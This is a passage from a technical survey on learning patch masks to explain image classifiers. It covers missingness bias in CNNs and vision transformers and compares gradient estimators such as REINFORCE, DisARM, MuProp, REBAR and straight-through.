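where D is the length of the key vectors, Mᵢⱼ is −∞ if token i or token j is hidden, and Mᵢⱼ is 0 otherwise. The softmax exponentiates each row and divides it by its sum, so an entry of −∞ becomes a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the class token's matches with three patches showing bird, water and sky are 2, 2 and 1. Leaving its attention to itself aside, the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the mask hides the water, they become 0.73, 0 and 0.27. A blacked-out water patch would still produce a token, and that token would still take a share of the attention.

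If the mask sets both the rows and columns of hidden tokens to −∞, the softmax of those rows is undefined. Two ways to avoid this are to use a large negative number instead, as in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024), or to block only the columns. If every layer blocks the hidden columns and the final layer ignores the hidden tokens, the prediction is the same as if the tokens had been deleted. Deletion saves computation, while blocking lets images with different numbers of visible patches share a batch. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax is not equivalent to blocking, because the remaining weights no longer add up to one.

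Deleting a token is all or nothing, which is why Jain and colleagues did not learn masks for ViT-S by backpropagation. Blocked attention can be written in a form that also accepts intermediate values. If aᵢⱼ is the match between tokens i and j, the weight

mⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ mₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

agrees with the hard version for visible tokens when every m is 0 or 1, and it has a derivative with respect to mⱼ. The gradient estimators in later sections can use this derivative while the network itself runs on a hard mask.

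Jain and colleagues conclude that deleting tokens avoids missingness bias without retraining. When they retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S on images with half the patches missing, ResNet-50 kept its predictions under masking much better than before, while ViT-S changed little. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) qualifies this conclusion. It compared several ways of removing random patches by measuring how far all the class probabilities moved from those for the whole image. As more patches were removed, blocking attention in an unmodified transformer no longer kept the probabilities close. After fine-tuning on partial images, blocking attention and filling with zeros performed about equally well, and better than every method without fine-tuning.

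The two results are compatible because a classifier's confidence can change while its top class stays the same. The difference matters for mask learning because the losses usually depend on confidence, and a mask that keeps 20 of 196 patches removes 90% of the image, far more than most transformers encounter in training.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a comparable method for convolutional networks, which they call layer masking. It applies the mask again at every layer, so the network processes only an irregularly shaped visible region. A single convolutional layer works as follows:

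1. Set all hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill the hidden positions along the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat outwards until the strip is as wide as the filter.
3. Apply the convolution.
4. Update the mask, marking an output position as visible if any of its inputs was visible.

Near its end, the network averages the features over visible positions only. The strip in step 2 is needed because many filters respond to edges, and a sudden jump from image to zeros is a strong edge. Without the strip, layer masking did little better than grey filler.

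With layer masking, a ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of each image's 16 by 16 patches were removed at random. Its accuracy averaged over all amounts of masking was 57.7%, compared with 24.0% when the hidden patches were filled with grey and 18.1% when they were filled with black. The network needed no retraining, so the results describe the original classifier.

The advantage depends on how the classifier was trained. Some training recipes cover parts of each image with grey to make the network more robust. For a ResNet-50 trained this way, grey filler gave an average accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 60.5% for layer masking. This network had been trained on images with grey squares but not with altered layers.

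### The shape of a mask can reveal the class

Even a perfectly neutral colour leaves an outline of what it covers. If a mask removes a pair of sunglasses exactly along their edge and fills the gap with black, the black shape still looks like sunglasses.

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect on images the network had classified correctly. They hid each object along its outline and recorded how often the network still gave the right class. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each to the opposite corner, and repeated the test. The broken mask covers the same area with the same filler, but its outline no longer matches the object. Of the methods tested, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the broken one, so it depended least on shape. With black or grey filler, the network recognised classes such as sunglasses and obelisks far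 too often from the gap alone.

The outline of the mask could lead to a false finding of spurious reliance. If the classifier still outputs "sunglasses" after the glasses are hidden, an auditor may conclude that it recognises them from the face, when it is using the outline. The opposite error also occurs. Blacking out a prairie grouse often changed the prediction to "black grouse", which made the visible surroundings look less useful than they were. Training with grey patches raised accuracy under grey filler but did not remove the dependence on the mask's shape for classes like sunglasses.

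A grid of large squares traces outlines only coarsely, which limits how much the mask's shape can reveal. Deleting the hidden tokens doesn't remove the shape, because the remaining tokens keep their position codes. A transformer trained on masked images can use these codes to locate the gap and learn from its shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi expect deletion to make a transformer insensitive to the mask's shape as well as its colour, which is too optimistic for a predictor trained this way.

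### Early and late masking

All these methods use early masking, which hides patches before the network can mix their contents with the rest of the image. Late masking lets the network process the whole image and then sets the deep features at the hidden positions to zero. If h is the main body of the network and g its final layers, early masking computes g(h(x ⊙ m)) and late masking computes g(h(x) ⊙ m′), where m′ is the mask at the resolution of the features.

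With late masking, an image's features can be computed once and reused for any number of masks. But this fails to isolate the visible region, because a transformer's tokens have already exchanged information by then. If a bird token's state has become 70% bird and 30% water, deleting the water token doesn't remove that 30%. Convolutional networks spread information more slowly because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, but over dozens of layers these neighbourhoods grow to cover much of the image.

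Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured how accuracy depends on where the mask is applied. They trained networks to recognise 200 bird species, using masks from a separate segmentation network trained on human-drawn outlines. Because the masks were not learned with the classifier, the comparison isolates the effect of their placement. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on Waterbird200, which shows the same species against replaced backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning the whole network.

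| Masking | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary photographs | ConvNeXt-B, replaced backgrounds | ViT-B, ordinary photographs | ViT-B, replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 76.2 | 89.4 | 68.4 |
| Late | 88.8 | 78.4 | 90.7 | 74.8 |
| Early | 90.3 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 88.8 |

On ordinary photographs, the three versions of each network are within about two points of one another. With replaced backgrounds, early masking scores 14 points higher than late masking for the transformer and almost 9 higher for the convolutional network. The 2025 paper on two-stage transformers cites the transformer's scores of 88.8% and 74.8% as reference points for its own learned masks.

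The gap between early and late masking depends on the rest of the design. The transformer in the table classified from its class token and the average of its patch tokens. When Aniraj and colleagues used only the patch tokens, late masking improved to 84.5% and early masking to 89.2%, leaving a gap of 4.7 points. When they froze the main body of each network and trained only the last layer, late masking raised the convolutional network from 66.0% to 78.0% but did not improve the transformer. This fits the idea that convolutional features stay closer to their place in the image than transformer features do.

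Masking at intermediate depths gives intermediate results. For the smallest ConvNeXt, accuracy on replaced backgrounds was 77.2% with masking after the last stage, 81.2% with masking one stage earlier, and 88.0% with masking of the image itself. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* reports a similar pattern for transformers, where blocking attention from an earlier layer onwards found the important patches better.

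### Correcting the bias afterwards

An auditor sometimes can't retrain a classifier or change its layers, for instance because it is available only through an online service. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) propose correcting the classifier's outputs instead. Their method, MCal, replaces the vector z of raw class scores for a masked image with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are trained so that the corrected prediction on a randomly masked image matches the classifier's original prediction on the full image. The training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, because the bias grows as more of the image is hidden.

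To measure the bias, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on full images. If a classifier divides its predictions equally between "tumour" and "healthy" on full scans, but predicts "healthy" for 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. In one of their examples, a vision transformer identified a brain tumour correctly, but switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Transformers can therefore show missingness bias too when the filler is black.

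Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or attention masking did, without lowering accuracy. The bias measure is lenient because it depends only on overall class frequencies, so a classifier that guessed at random in the right proportions would score a perfect zero. MCal is also fitted on random masks, whereas mask learning searches for unusual ones, and nobody has shown that the correction works on the masks such a search finds. With 1,000 classes, W and b have about a million entries, enough to overfit a small sample. MCal is a reasonable fallback for a classifier with few classes, but its masks still need checking with a second method of hiding patches.

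### Which method to choose

For an existing convolutional network, if training covered parts of the images with a particular colour, that colour is the best filler; otherwise, layer masking is the better default. For a new network, the simplest solution is to mask the input and include randomly masked images in training, with the same filler that the learned masks will use.

For a transformer, the default is to delete the hidden patches' tokens or block attention to them from the first layer onwards. A new model should also be trained on partial images. Fine-tuning an existing classifier on partial images makes its confidence more reliable when few patches remain, but it produces a different classifier.

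With either type of network, a quick way to test the filler before learning masks is to hide random patches in a few hundred images, at the same rate as the intended masks, and count how often each class is predicted. If most predictions fall in one or two classes, the filler is influencing the output, and masks learned with it will partly reflect the filler's effect.

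## Why a hard mask blocks backpropagation, and gradients that are right on average

Whatever replaces a hidden patch, the choice to hide it is still a zero or a one, and backpropagation can't pass through that choice. An image with a single patch is enough to show the problem and most of the remedies. Suppose the classifier's loss is

L(s) = ln(1 + exp(4 − 8s)),

where s is the mask value. Hiding the patch gives L(0) = 4.018 and keeping it gives L(1) = 0.018, so training should learn to keep it. The size penalty can be left out here. Its gradient for each keep probability is simply λ, so it needs no estimate.

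### A threshold and a coin flip

Suppose the selector outputs a score a and keeps the patch when a is above 0. As a rises, the loss stays at 4.018 until a reaches 0, drops to 0.018, and stays there. For a weight w in the selector, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂m)(∂m/∂a)(∂a/∂w),

and the middle factor is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Every weight in the selector therefore receives a gradient of zero, however bad the mask is. If a predictor is training at the same time, it still learns, because its weights come after the mask.

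Drawing the mask at random doesn't help by itself. A computer draws m by picking a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and setting m = 1 if u is below p. With u = 0.3, every p above 0.3 gives the same mask and the same loss, so the derivative for that draw is zero again.

But p does change how often each mask comes up. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.51, 1% of draws switch from hidden to kept, and each switch lowers the loss by 4. The average loss therefore falls by 0.04, a slope of −4. Training needs this derivative of the average loss, but backpropagation through individual draws computes the average of their derivatives, which is zero.

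### The gradient of the expected loss

With N patches drawn independently, the expected loss is

E[L] = Σ P(m) L(m),

summed over all 2ᴺ masks, where P(m) multiplies pᵢ for every kept patch and 1 − pᵢ for every hidden one. For a given image and classifier, each L(m) is a fixed number. The sum is therefore a polynomial in the keep probabilities, which is smooth even though the loss of a single mask jumps.

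The slope for patch i, already used to explain λ, comes from splitting the masks into those that keep the patch and those that hide it:

E[L] = pᵢ E[L | mᵢ = 1] + (1 − pᵢ) E[L | mᵢ = 0].

Neither average on the right depends on pᵢ, so the gradient is the first minus the second:

∂E[L]/∂pᵢ = E[L | mᵢ = 1] − E[L | mᵢ = 0].

In the earlier example of an object patch and a background patch, each with a keep probability of 0.5, this gives (0.051 + 0.105)/2 − (0.073 + 0.693)/2 = −0.305 for the object and −0.337 for the background.

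Most methods adjust the logit aᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) instead of pᵢ, because a logit can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Since pᵢ = σ(aᵢ) has slope pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the gradient for the logit is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(E[L | mᵢ = 1] − E[L | mᵢ = 0]).

In the one-patch example at p = 0.5, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.25 × (−4) = −1. Gradient descent subtracts this negative value, so the logit rises and the patch is kept more often.

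Computing the exact gradient takes one forward pass (one run of the classifier) for every possible mask. A 4 by 4 grid has 65,536 masks, which is already a lot of computation for one training step on one image, and trying every mask on a 14 by 14 grid is infeasible. Training therefore has to estimate the gradient from a few randomly drawn masks.

### The score-function estimator

The usual starting point is the identity ∂P/∂a = P × ∂ln P/∂a, which turns the derivative of a probability back into an average that can be sampled:

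∂E[L]/∂aᵢ = Σ L(m) ∂P(m)/∂aᵢ = E[L(m) ∂ln P(m)/∂aᵢ].

For a keep-or-hide draw, ∂ln P(m)/∂aᵢ works out to mᵢ − pᵢ. The estimate from a single mask is therefore

ĝᵢ = (mᵢ − pᵢ) L(m).

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a family of learning rules of this form and proved that their average update follows the gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, proved the binary case directly. Hold the other patches fixed, and write L₁ and L₀ for the loss with patch i kept and hidden. With probability pᵢ the estimate is (1 − pᵢ)L₁, and with probability 1 − pᵢ it is −pᵢL₀. Its average is

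pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)L₁ − (1 − pᵢ)pᵢL₀ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(L₁ − L₀),

which, averaged over the other patches, is the exact gradient. The estimator has no bias.

It also needs only the loss and the drawn mask, not the classifier's derivatives, so it works with a classifier available only through an online service. If a selector produces the logits, ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient estimates from the logits to the selector's weights.

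The drawback is variance. In the one-patch example at p = 0.5, the estimate is −2.009 when the patch is hidden and 0.009 when it is kept. These average to −1, but the estimate has the wrong sign whenever the patch is kept, which is half the time. An update from one of those draws would make the patch slightly less likely to be kept, even though it has just helped the classifier.

Yin and Zhou (2018), in *ARM*, give an example where the score-function estimator fails badly. They adjusted one keep probability, p, to maximise the average of (m − 0.501)², which is 0.251 for a hidden patch and 0.249 for a kept one, so the right answer is p = 0. In one run with a step size of 0.1, the estimator had moved p close to 1 after 2,000 steps. Its noise scales with the values themselves, which are about 0.25, rather than with their difference, which is only 0.002.

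### Baselines

That suggests subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the loss:

ĝᵢ = (mᵢ − pᵢ)(L(m) − b).

Because mᵢ − pᵢ averages to zero, the added term −b(mᵢ − pᵢ) does too, so the estimator stays unbiased. In the one-patch example, setting b = 2.018 removes the noise completely, because the estimate is 0.5 × (0.018 − 2.018) = −1 when the patch is kept and −0.5 × (4.018 − 2.018) = −1 when it is hidden.

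Bengio and colleagues derive the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate, which is an average of the loss weighted by (mᵢ − pᵢ)². For one patch, this equals (1 − p)L(1) + pL(0). At p = 0.9 it is 3.618, while the average loss is 0.418, because the rare hidden draw gets most of the weight. They suggest tracking the weighted average's numerator and denominator separately for each unit. Williams describes a simpler choice, a running average of past losses. The baseline can also depend on the image, which helps because some images are harder than others, but it must not depend on the value drawn for that patch.

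When several masks are drawn for the same image, the leave-one-out baseline for each mask is the average of the losses already computed for the others. Dong, Mnih and Tucker, in *Coupled Gradient Estimators for Discrete Latent Variables*, call this a much more effective use of several draws than plain averaging, which reduces the variance only in proportion to the number of draws. They also explain that variance matters in practice because it limits the step size at which training remains stable. In the 2013 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the part of the network trained with the score-function estimator needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest.

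### Why the noise remains with 196 patches

In the example above, a constant baseline removed all the noise because the loss depended on only one patch's random choice. On a 14 by 14 grid, the loss also depends on the other 195 patches' choices, which add noise to each patch's gradient estimate.

Suppose the same total drop of 4 is spread evenly over 196 patches, so that keeping any patch lowers the loss by d = 4/196 ≈ 0.0204. At p = 0.5, the true gradient for each logit is −d/4 = −0.0051. With the best constant baseline, the estimate for patch i is this value plus

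−d (mᵢ − ½) × Σ (mⱼ − ½), summed over the other 195 patches.

The extra term averages to zero, but its standard deviation is d√195/4 ≈ 0.071, which is 14 times the gradient. The baseline still helps, since without it the standard deviation would be 1.01, or 198 times the gradient. But even with it, reducing the noise to the size of the gradient would take about 195 draws.

For the same effort, one could draw a single mask and flip each patch in turn. This takes 197 forward passes and measures each patch's effect with the others held fixed. The result is exact in this example because the effects add up, but in a real classifier a patch's effect depends on which others are visible, so some noise would remain.

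This noise is less of a problem for a selector than for masks fitted to single images. All images share the selector's weights, so the noise partly averages out over a batch. When a mask is fitted to a single image, each patch has its own logit, which is updated using only its own draws.

### Paired opposite draws

Two estimators reduce the noise by drawing masks in opposite pairs. For each patch, they draw one random number u between 0 and 1. The first mask keeps the patch if u < p, and the second keeps it if 1 − u < p. Each mask still keeps the patch with probability p, but the two disagree as often as possible. When p = 0.5 they always disagree, and when p = 0.25 they disagree half the time and otherwise both hide the patch.

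Yin and Zhou's ARM (augment-REINFORCE-merge) multiplies the difference between the two losses by a factor that depends on u. In the one-patch example at p = 0.5, its estimates are spread evenly between −2 and 0, with a variance of 0.33, compared with 1.02 for the raw score function. Yin and Zhou prove that, for a single binary variable and a loss that never changes sign, ARM's worst-case variance is at most 16/25 of the score function's.

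The exact value of u is irrelevant to the loss, though, which depends only on the two masks. Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2020), in *DisARM*, therefore average over every u that would have produced the same pair. If m and m̃ are the two masks, their estimate is

ĝᵢ = ½ (L(m) − L(m̃)) (mᵢ − m̃ᵢ) max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

When the masks agree on a patch, its estimate is zero. In the one-patch example at p = 0.5, they always disagree, and the estimate is always −1. DisARM's variance never exceeds ARM's, because averaging out irrelevant randomness cannot increase it.

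Both methods need two forward passes and no derivative of the classifier. Yin and Zhou measured only 20 to 30% more computing time than for the plain score function, but their networks were small. With a large frozen classifier, the forward passes take up most of the computing time, so running two instead of one roughly doubles it.

The fair comparison is therefore with two independent draws and a leave-one-out baseline. Dong and colleagues ran this comparison on variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct it. Each code had 200 binary variables, close to the number of patches in a 14 by 14 grid. They scored each estimator by a lower bound on the log-probability of the training images, where higher is better. On handwritten digits with a nonlinear network, ARM reached −107.3, DisARM −102.6 and the leave-one-out baseline −102.5. DisARM had lower gradient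 variance than the leave-one-out baseline in every comparison, but this improved training consistently only for linear networks.

The example with 196 additive patches suggests why the gain can be small. At p = 0.5, subtracting the losses of two opposite masks cancels the part of the loss they share, which contributes only noise. The example has almost no shared part to cancel, and the noise is still 14 times the gradient. Dong and colleagues point out that opposite pairs can even raise the variance, because very different masks can have very different losses. Their blend of the two kinds of pair remains unbiased and can be tuned to the problem.

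DisARM is still a reasonable default when only the classifier's outputs are available. *Probabilistic Best Subset Selection*, a paper on choosing variables for regression, independently derived the same estimator and called it U2G. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) uses the estimator to select variables and averages over repeated pairs to reduce the noise further.

### Control variates: MuProp and REBAR

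A baseline is the simplest case of a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the estimate and has a known average. Subtracting it removes noise, and adding its average back keeps the estimate unbiased. With the best scaling, a control variate whose correlation with the estimate is ρ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance.

If the classifier's derivatives are available, they can supply a much better control variate than a constant. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *MuProp*, run the network once with every binary value replaced by its average. For a patch mask, this means a soft mask equal to the keep probabilities. Backpropagation gives the slope L′ⱼ(p) for each mask value, and together these slopes predict the loss of any hard mask. The score function then has to account only for the error of the prediction:

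ĝᵢ = (mᵢ − pᵢ)[L(m) − L(p) − Σ L′ⱼ(p)(mⱼ − pⱼ)] + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)L′ᵢ(p).

In the one-patch example at p = 0.5, the estimates are −0.34 and −1.66, and adding a constant baseline makes both −1. With the 196 additive patches, the prediction is perfect and removes all the noise, which neither a constant baseline nor opposite pairs could do. Real losses are curved, however. In the one-patch example at p = 0.9, the slope at the soft mask is −0.31, while the true difference between keeping and hiding is −4, so the correction removes little noise, although the estimate is still right on average.

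The table compares the estimators at p = 0.5, using values calculated from their formulas. The last column gives the standard deviation divided by the size of the true gradient.

| Estimator | Masks run through the classifier | Variance, one patch | Relative noise, 196 additive patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | 1 hard | 1.02 | 198 |
| Score function, best constant baseline | 1 hard | 0 | 14 |
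| Two independent draws, leave-one-out | 2 hard | 1.00 | 14 |
| ARM | 2 hard | 0.33 | 16 |
| DisARM | 2 hard | 0 | 14 |
| MuProp, no baseline | 1 hard and 1 soft | 0.44 | 0 |
| Flipping every patch | one more than the number of patches | 0 | 0 |

Gu and colleagues tested MuProp on predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, through layers of 200 binary units. With two such layers, the test loss was 63.2 for the score function with a learned baseline and 56.7 for MuProp. With three layers, the losses were 100.6 and 57.2. The straight-through estimator, a biased shortcut that the next section covers, did slightly better than MuProp in both cases (56.1 and 54.4), so an unbiased estimator does not guarantee a better result after limited training.

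MuProp's soft mask is fixed, and a network can respond to it quite differently from the way it responds to hard masks. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, use a random soft mask that stays closer to the hard one. For each patch:

1. Compute z = a + ln(u/(1 − u)) from a random u. The hard value m is 1 if z is above 0, and the soft value is s = σ(z/T), where T is a temperature. A low T brings s close to 0 or 1.
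2. Draw a second soft value s̃ at random from those that would have gone with the same hard value m.
3. Combine the three losses, with a scaling constant c:

ĝ = (m − p)[L(m) − c L(s̃)] + c [∂L(s)/∂a − ∂L(s̃)/∂a].

The terms with c cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased at any temperature T, and training can adjust both T and c to lower the variance. Using the soft mask alone would give a biased gradient. Tucker and colleagues show this by minimising the average of (m − 0.45)², for which the best mask always hides the patch. The soft-mask estimator settled on a keep probability that left the mask random, while all the unbiased estimators converged to the correct solution.

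In their generative tests, plots of log variance show that REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased estimators. On the half-digit task with a nonlinear network, the training loss was 54.1 with a learned baseline, 47.6 with MuProp and 46.4 with REBAR. These results compare equal numbers of steps, but MuProp and REBAR take about twice as much computation per step as a learned baseline. Yin and Zhou found that their own method, ARM, ran six to eight times faster per step than REBAR and its successor RELAX.

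For patch masks, both methods also require the classifier to accept soft masks, so it cannot delete tokens but can use the weighted form of attention described earlier. REAL-X, a method for training a selector and predictor covered in a later section, uses REBAR.

### Keep probabilities near 0 and 1

The size penalty pushes keep probabilities towards 0 or 1, where estimates from pairs of masks become less reliable. DisARM gives a nonzero estimate for a patch only when the two masks disagree on it, which happens with probability 2 × min(p, 1 − p). At p = 0.01 in the one-patch example, 98% of pairs give an estimate of zero, and the other 2% give 50 times the true gradient. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) gives the general formula: if an estimate is nonzero with probability q and has the correct average G, its variance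 is G²(1/q − 1). In this example, the variance is 49 times the squared gradient. There is a 36% chance that all the estimates in a run of 50 pairs are zero, so the gradient can appear to be zero during training even though the estimator is unbiased.

More patches make the noise worse. *Gradient Estimation for Binary Latent Variables via Gradient Variance Clipping* (Kunes, Yin and colleagues, 2022) derives DisARM's exact variance for a loss that is the sum of each variable's separate effect. By this formula, with 196 patches all at p = 0.5, the variance is 195 times the squared gradient. If one patch moves to p = 0.01 and the rest stay at 0.5, the variance for that patch rises to about 9,800 times the squared gradient, so the noise is 99 times the gradient. Training logits instead of probabilities does not change the relative noise, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the estimates and the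 gradient equally. Kunes and colleagues note that it may ease the problem by keeping the estimates small, but in several of their settings it made training slower.

If an unlucky run of draws pushes a patch to the wrong end, it may then stay there. In one test, the task was to set 20 binary variables so that their sum was as close as possible to 0.499, and both DisARM and the leave-one-out baseline frequently failed to find the solution.

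Their alternative picks one patch at random, measures the loss with that patch kept and with it hidden, and multiplies the difference by the number of patches, N. This takes two forward passes, and all other patches get an estimate of zero for that step. For an additive loss, the variance of the estimate is N − 1 times the squared gradient whatever the keep probabilities are, so it matches DisARM's at p = 0.5 and does not grow as p approaches 0 or 1.

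*Variance clipping* combines the two by using the single-patch measurement for patches whose keep probability is within a threshold of 0 or 1, and DisARM for the rest. The gradient stays correct on average, whereas ordinary gradient clipping introduces bias by cutting off large values. The standard threshold is 1/(2N), or about 0.0026 for 196 patches. Below it, the combination provably has no more variance than DisARM if changing additional patches never brings two losses closer together. An image classifier can easily break this condition, since one patch may raise the loss by as much as another lowers it.

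The experiment most like mask learning was a regression with 200 candidate variables, of which only three mattered, and a fixed penalty for each variable kept. At a moderate noise level, variance clipping found all three in every run and kept almost nothing else. DisARM found 66% of them and the leave-one-out baseline 53%, and both also kept 4 to 6% of the irrelevant variables. At the highest noise level, variance clipping found 67%, DisARM 40% and the leave-one-out baseline 43%. These runs used a much wider threshold of 0.33, so most of the advantage came from measuring one variable at a time. A classifier's loss is far less regular than a regression's, and Kunes and colleagues recommend returning to 1/(2N) for such losses. At that threshold, the method differs from DisARM only for patches whose probability of being kept is already near 0 or 1.

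## The straight-through estimator and its bias

The straight-through estimator avoids most of the noise of the unbiased estimators by using the classifier's derivatives. It runs the classifier on a hard mask, then backpropagates as if each mask value had been the keep probability. One forward and one backward pass give a gradient estimate for every patch, but the average of these estimates over sampled masks usually differs from the true gradient.

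### How it works

In the chain rule, the straight-through estimator replaces the zero derivative of the hard choice with the slope of the sigmoid, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ):

ĝᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ∂L/∂mᵢ,

where ∂L/∂mᵢ is the derivative of the loss at the hard mask that was drawn. In code, the change takes one line:

```
p    = sigmoid(a)                    # keep probabilities
m    = (uniform(N) < p)              # hard mask of zeros and ones
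m_st = m + p - stop_gradient(p)      # value of m, derivative of p
loss = classifier_loss(m_st * x + (1 - m_st) * filler) + lam * sum(p)
backpropagate(loss)
```

The function `stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. In the third line, the two copies of p cancel, so the classifier receives the hard mask. The derivative passes through the first copy. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach, 2020) gives the same construction for networks with binary units. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses an equivalent line to keep simulated reactions exact while obtaining a gradient.

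Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea in a 2012 online lecture, and Bengio and colleagues named it a year later. Hinton's version samples a binary value in the forward pass, then computes the backward pass as if the network had "transmitted the real valued probability", which gives the formula above. Bengio and colleagues instead describe backpropagating through the hard threshold as if it were the identity function, and their formula omits the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov and Yanush, 2020) found that many later papers credit each version to the wrong source. The name "straight-through estimator" alone therefore doesn't identify which version a paper uses.

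### Choosing a variant

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 at pᵢ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at pᵢ = 0.01, so including it makes the logit of a nearly always hidden patch change slowly. Omitting the factor removes this slowdown, and Bengio and colleagues got better results without it.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush conclude that the version with the sigmoid's slope follows the true gradient more closely when another network computes the logits. When the logits are free parameters, the identity version is also sound, because it amounts to mirror descent on the probabilities, a form of gradient descent that measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes. Their proof concerns networks with binary weights, but the logits of a mask fitted to a single image are also free parameters. The sigmoid's slope is therefore the safer default for a selector, and either version is reasonable for a mask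 fitted to one image.

The size penalty must use the same variant of the estimator as the loss. In the code above, backpropagation multiplies the gradients of both by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Switching only the loss to the identity version makes the penalty about eleven times weaker relative to the loss at p = 0.9. Shekhovtsov and Yanush found a similar mistake in a published method for variational autoencoders, which omitted a factor of 2 from the straight-through term but computed the other term exactly. The method's training loss was substantially worse at every learning rate they tried.

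The mask can also be set by a fixed threshold instead of drawn at random. Many networks with binary weights do this, keeping a value whenever its score is above zero. They often clip the substitute derivative too, setting it to 1 for scores between −1 and 1 and to 0 elsewhere. It is also possible to drop the logits and adjust the probabilities directly. In *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues did this to learn which connections of a graph to keep, resetting any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. They acknowledge that the gradients are biased, but report that training still found useful graphs.

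### Where the bias comes from

With one patch, the true gradient with respect to p is L(1) − L(0), which equals the integral of the slope between 0 and 1:

L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(s) ds.

The estimator returns L′(1) when the draw keeps the patch and L′(0) when it hides it, so its average is

p L′(1) + (1 − p) L′(0).

This approximation replaces the integral with the slopes at its two ends and weights them by p, although the true gradient doesn't depend on p. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the approximation as a forward Euler step, which starts at one point and extrapolates along the slope there.

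If the loss is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the estimate is exact on every draw. If the loss is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate, so the unweighted average of the two end slopes equals the integral. The estimator's expected value equals that average only at p = 0.5.

With many patches, the same comparison applies to each patch while the others stay fixed. The estimator is unbiased if the loss is linear in each mask value separately. A product such as s₁s₂ is linear in each value, so a classifier that needs two patches together does not necessarily cause bias. The bias comes from curvature in the loss as a single patch fades in or out.

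*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) explains the approximation in terms of individual draws. A small rise in p switches a few draws completely from hidden to kept, and the straight-through estimator replaces these rare switches with a small change in every draw. The replacement has the same effect only if the loss is linear between hidden and kept.

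In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) prove that no estimator that multiplies the slope at the drawn value by a weight is unbiased for all smooth functions. For example, the loss 1 − 3s² + 2s³ falls from 1 to 0 as the patch appears, but its slope is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1, so any such estimate is zero.

### Two worked cases

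The table compares the true gradient with the estimator's average for the one-patch example, L(s) = ln(1 + exp(4 − 8s)), and for L(s) = (s − 0.45)², the loss that Tucker and colleagues used to test biased estimators. All values are gradients with respect to p.

| Keep probability | One-patch example, true | One-patch example, estimated | (s − 0.45)², true | (s − 0.45)², estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
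| 0.1 | −4 | −7.08 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | −4 | −0.915 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | −4 | −0.221 | 0.1 | 1.08 |

The quadratic loss is 0.2025 when the patch is hidden and 0.3025 when it is kept, so training should learn to always hide it. The slope of the loss is −0.9 when the patch is hidden and 1.1 when it is kept, so the straight-through gradient estimate averages 2(p − 0.45), where p is the probability of keeping the patch. This average is negative whenever p is below 0.45, so gradient descent raises p when it should lower it. Training settles at p = 0.45, where the expected loss is 0.2475.

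The estimate 2(p − 0.45) is also the slope of (p − 0.45)², the loss of a soft mask with value p. For any quadratic loss with one patch, the straight-through estimator therefore trains toward the best soft mask, although the classifier only receives hard ones. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, proves a related result for a simple network with binary units. Under certain conditions, training with the identity version of the estimator is exactly a form of gradient descent on a different, convex loss.

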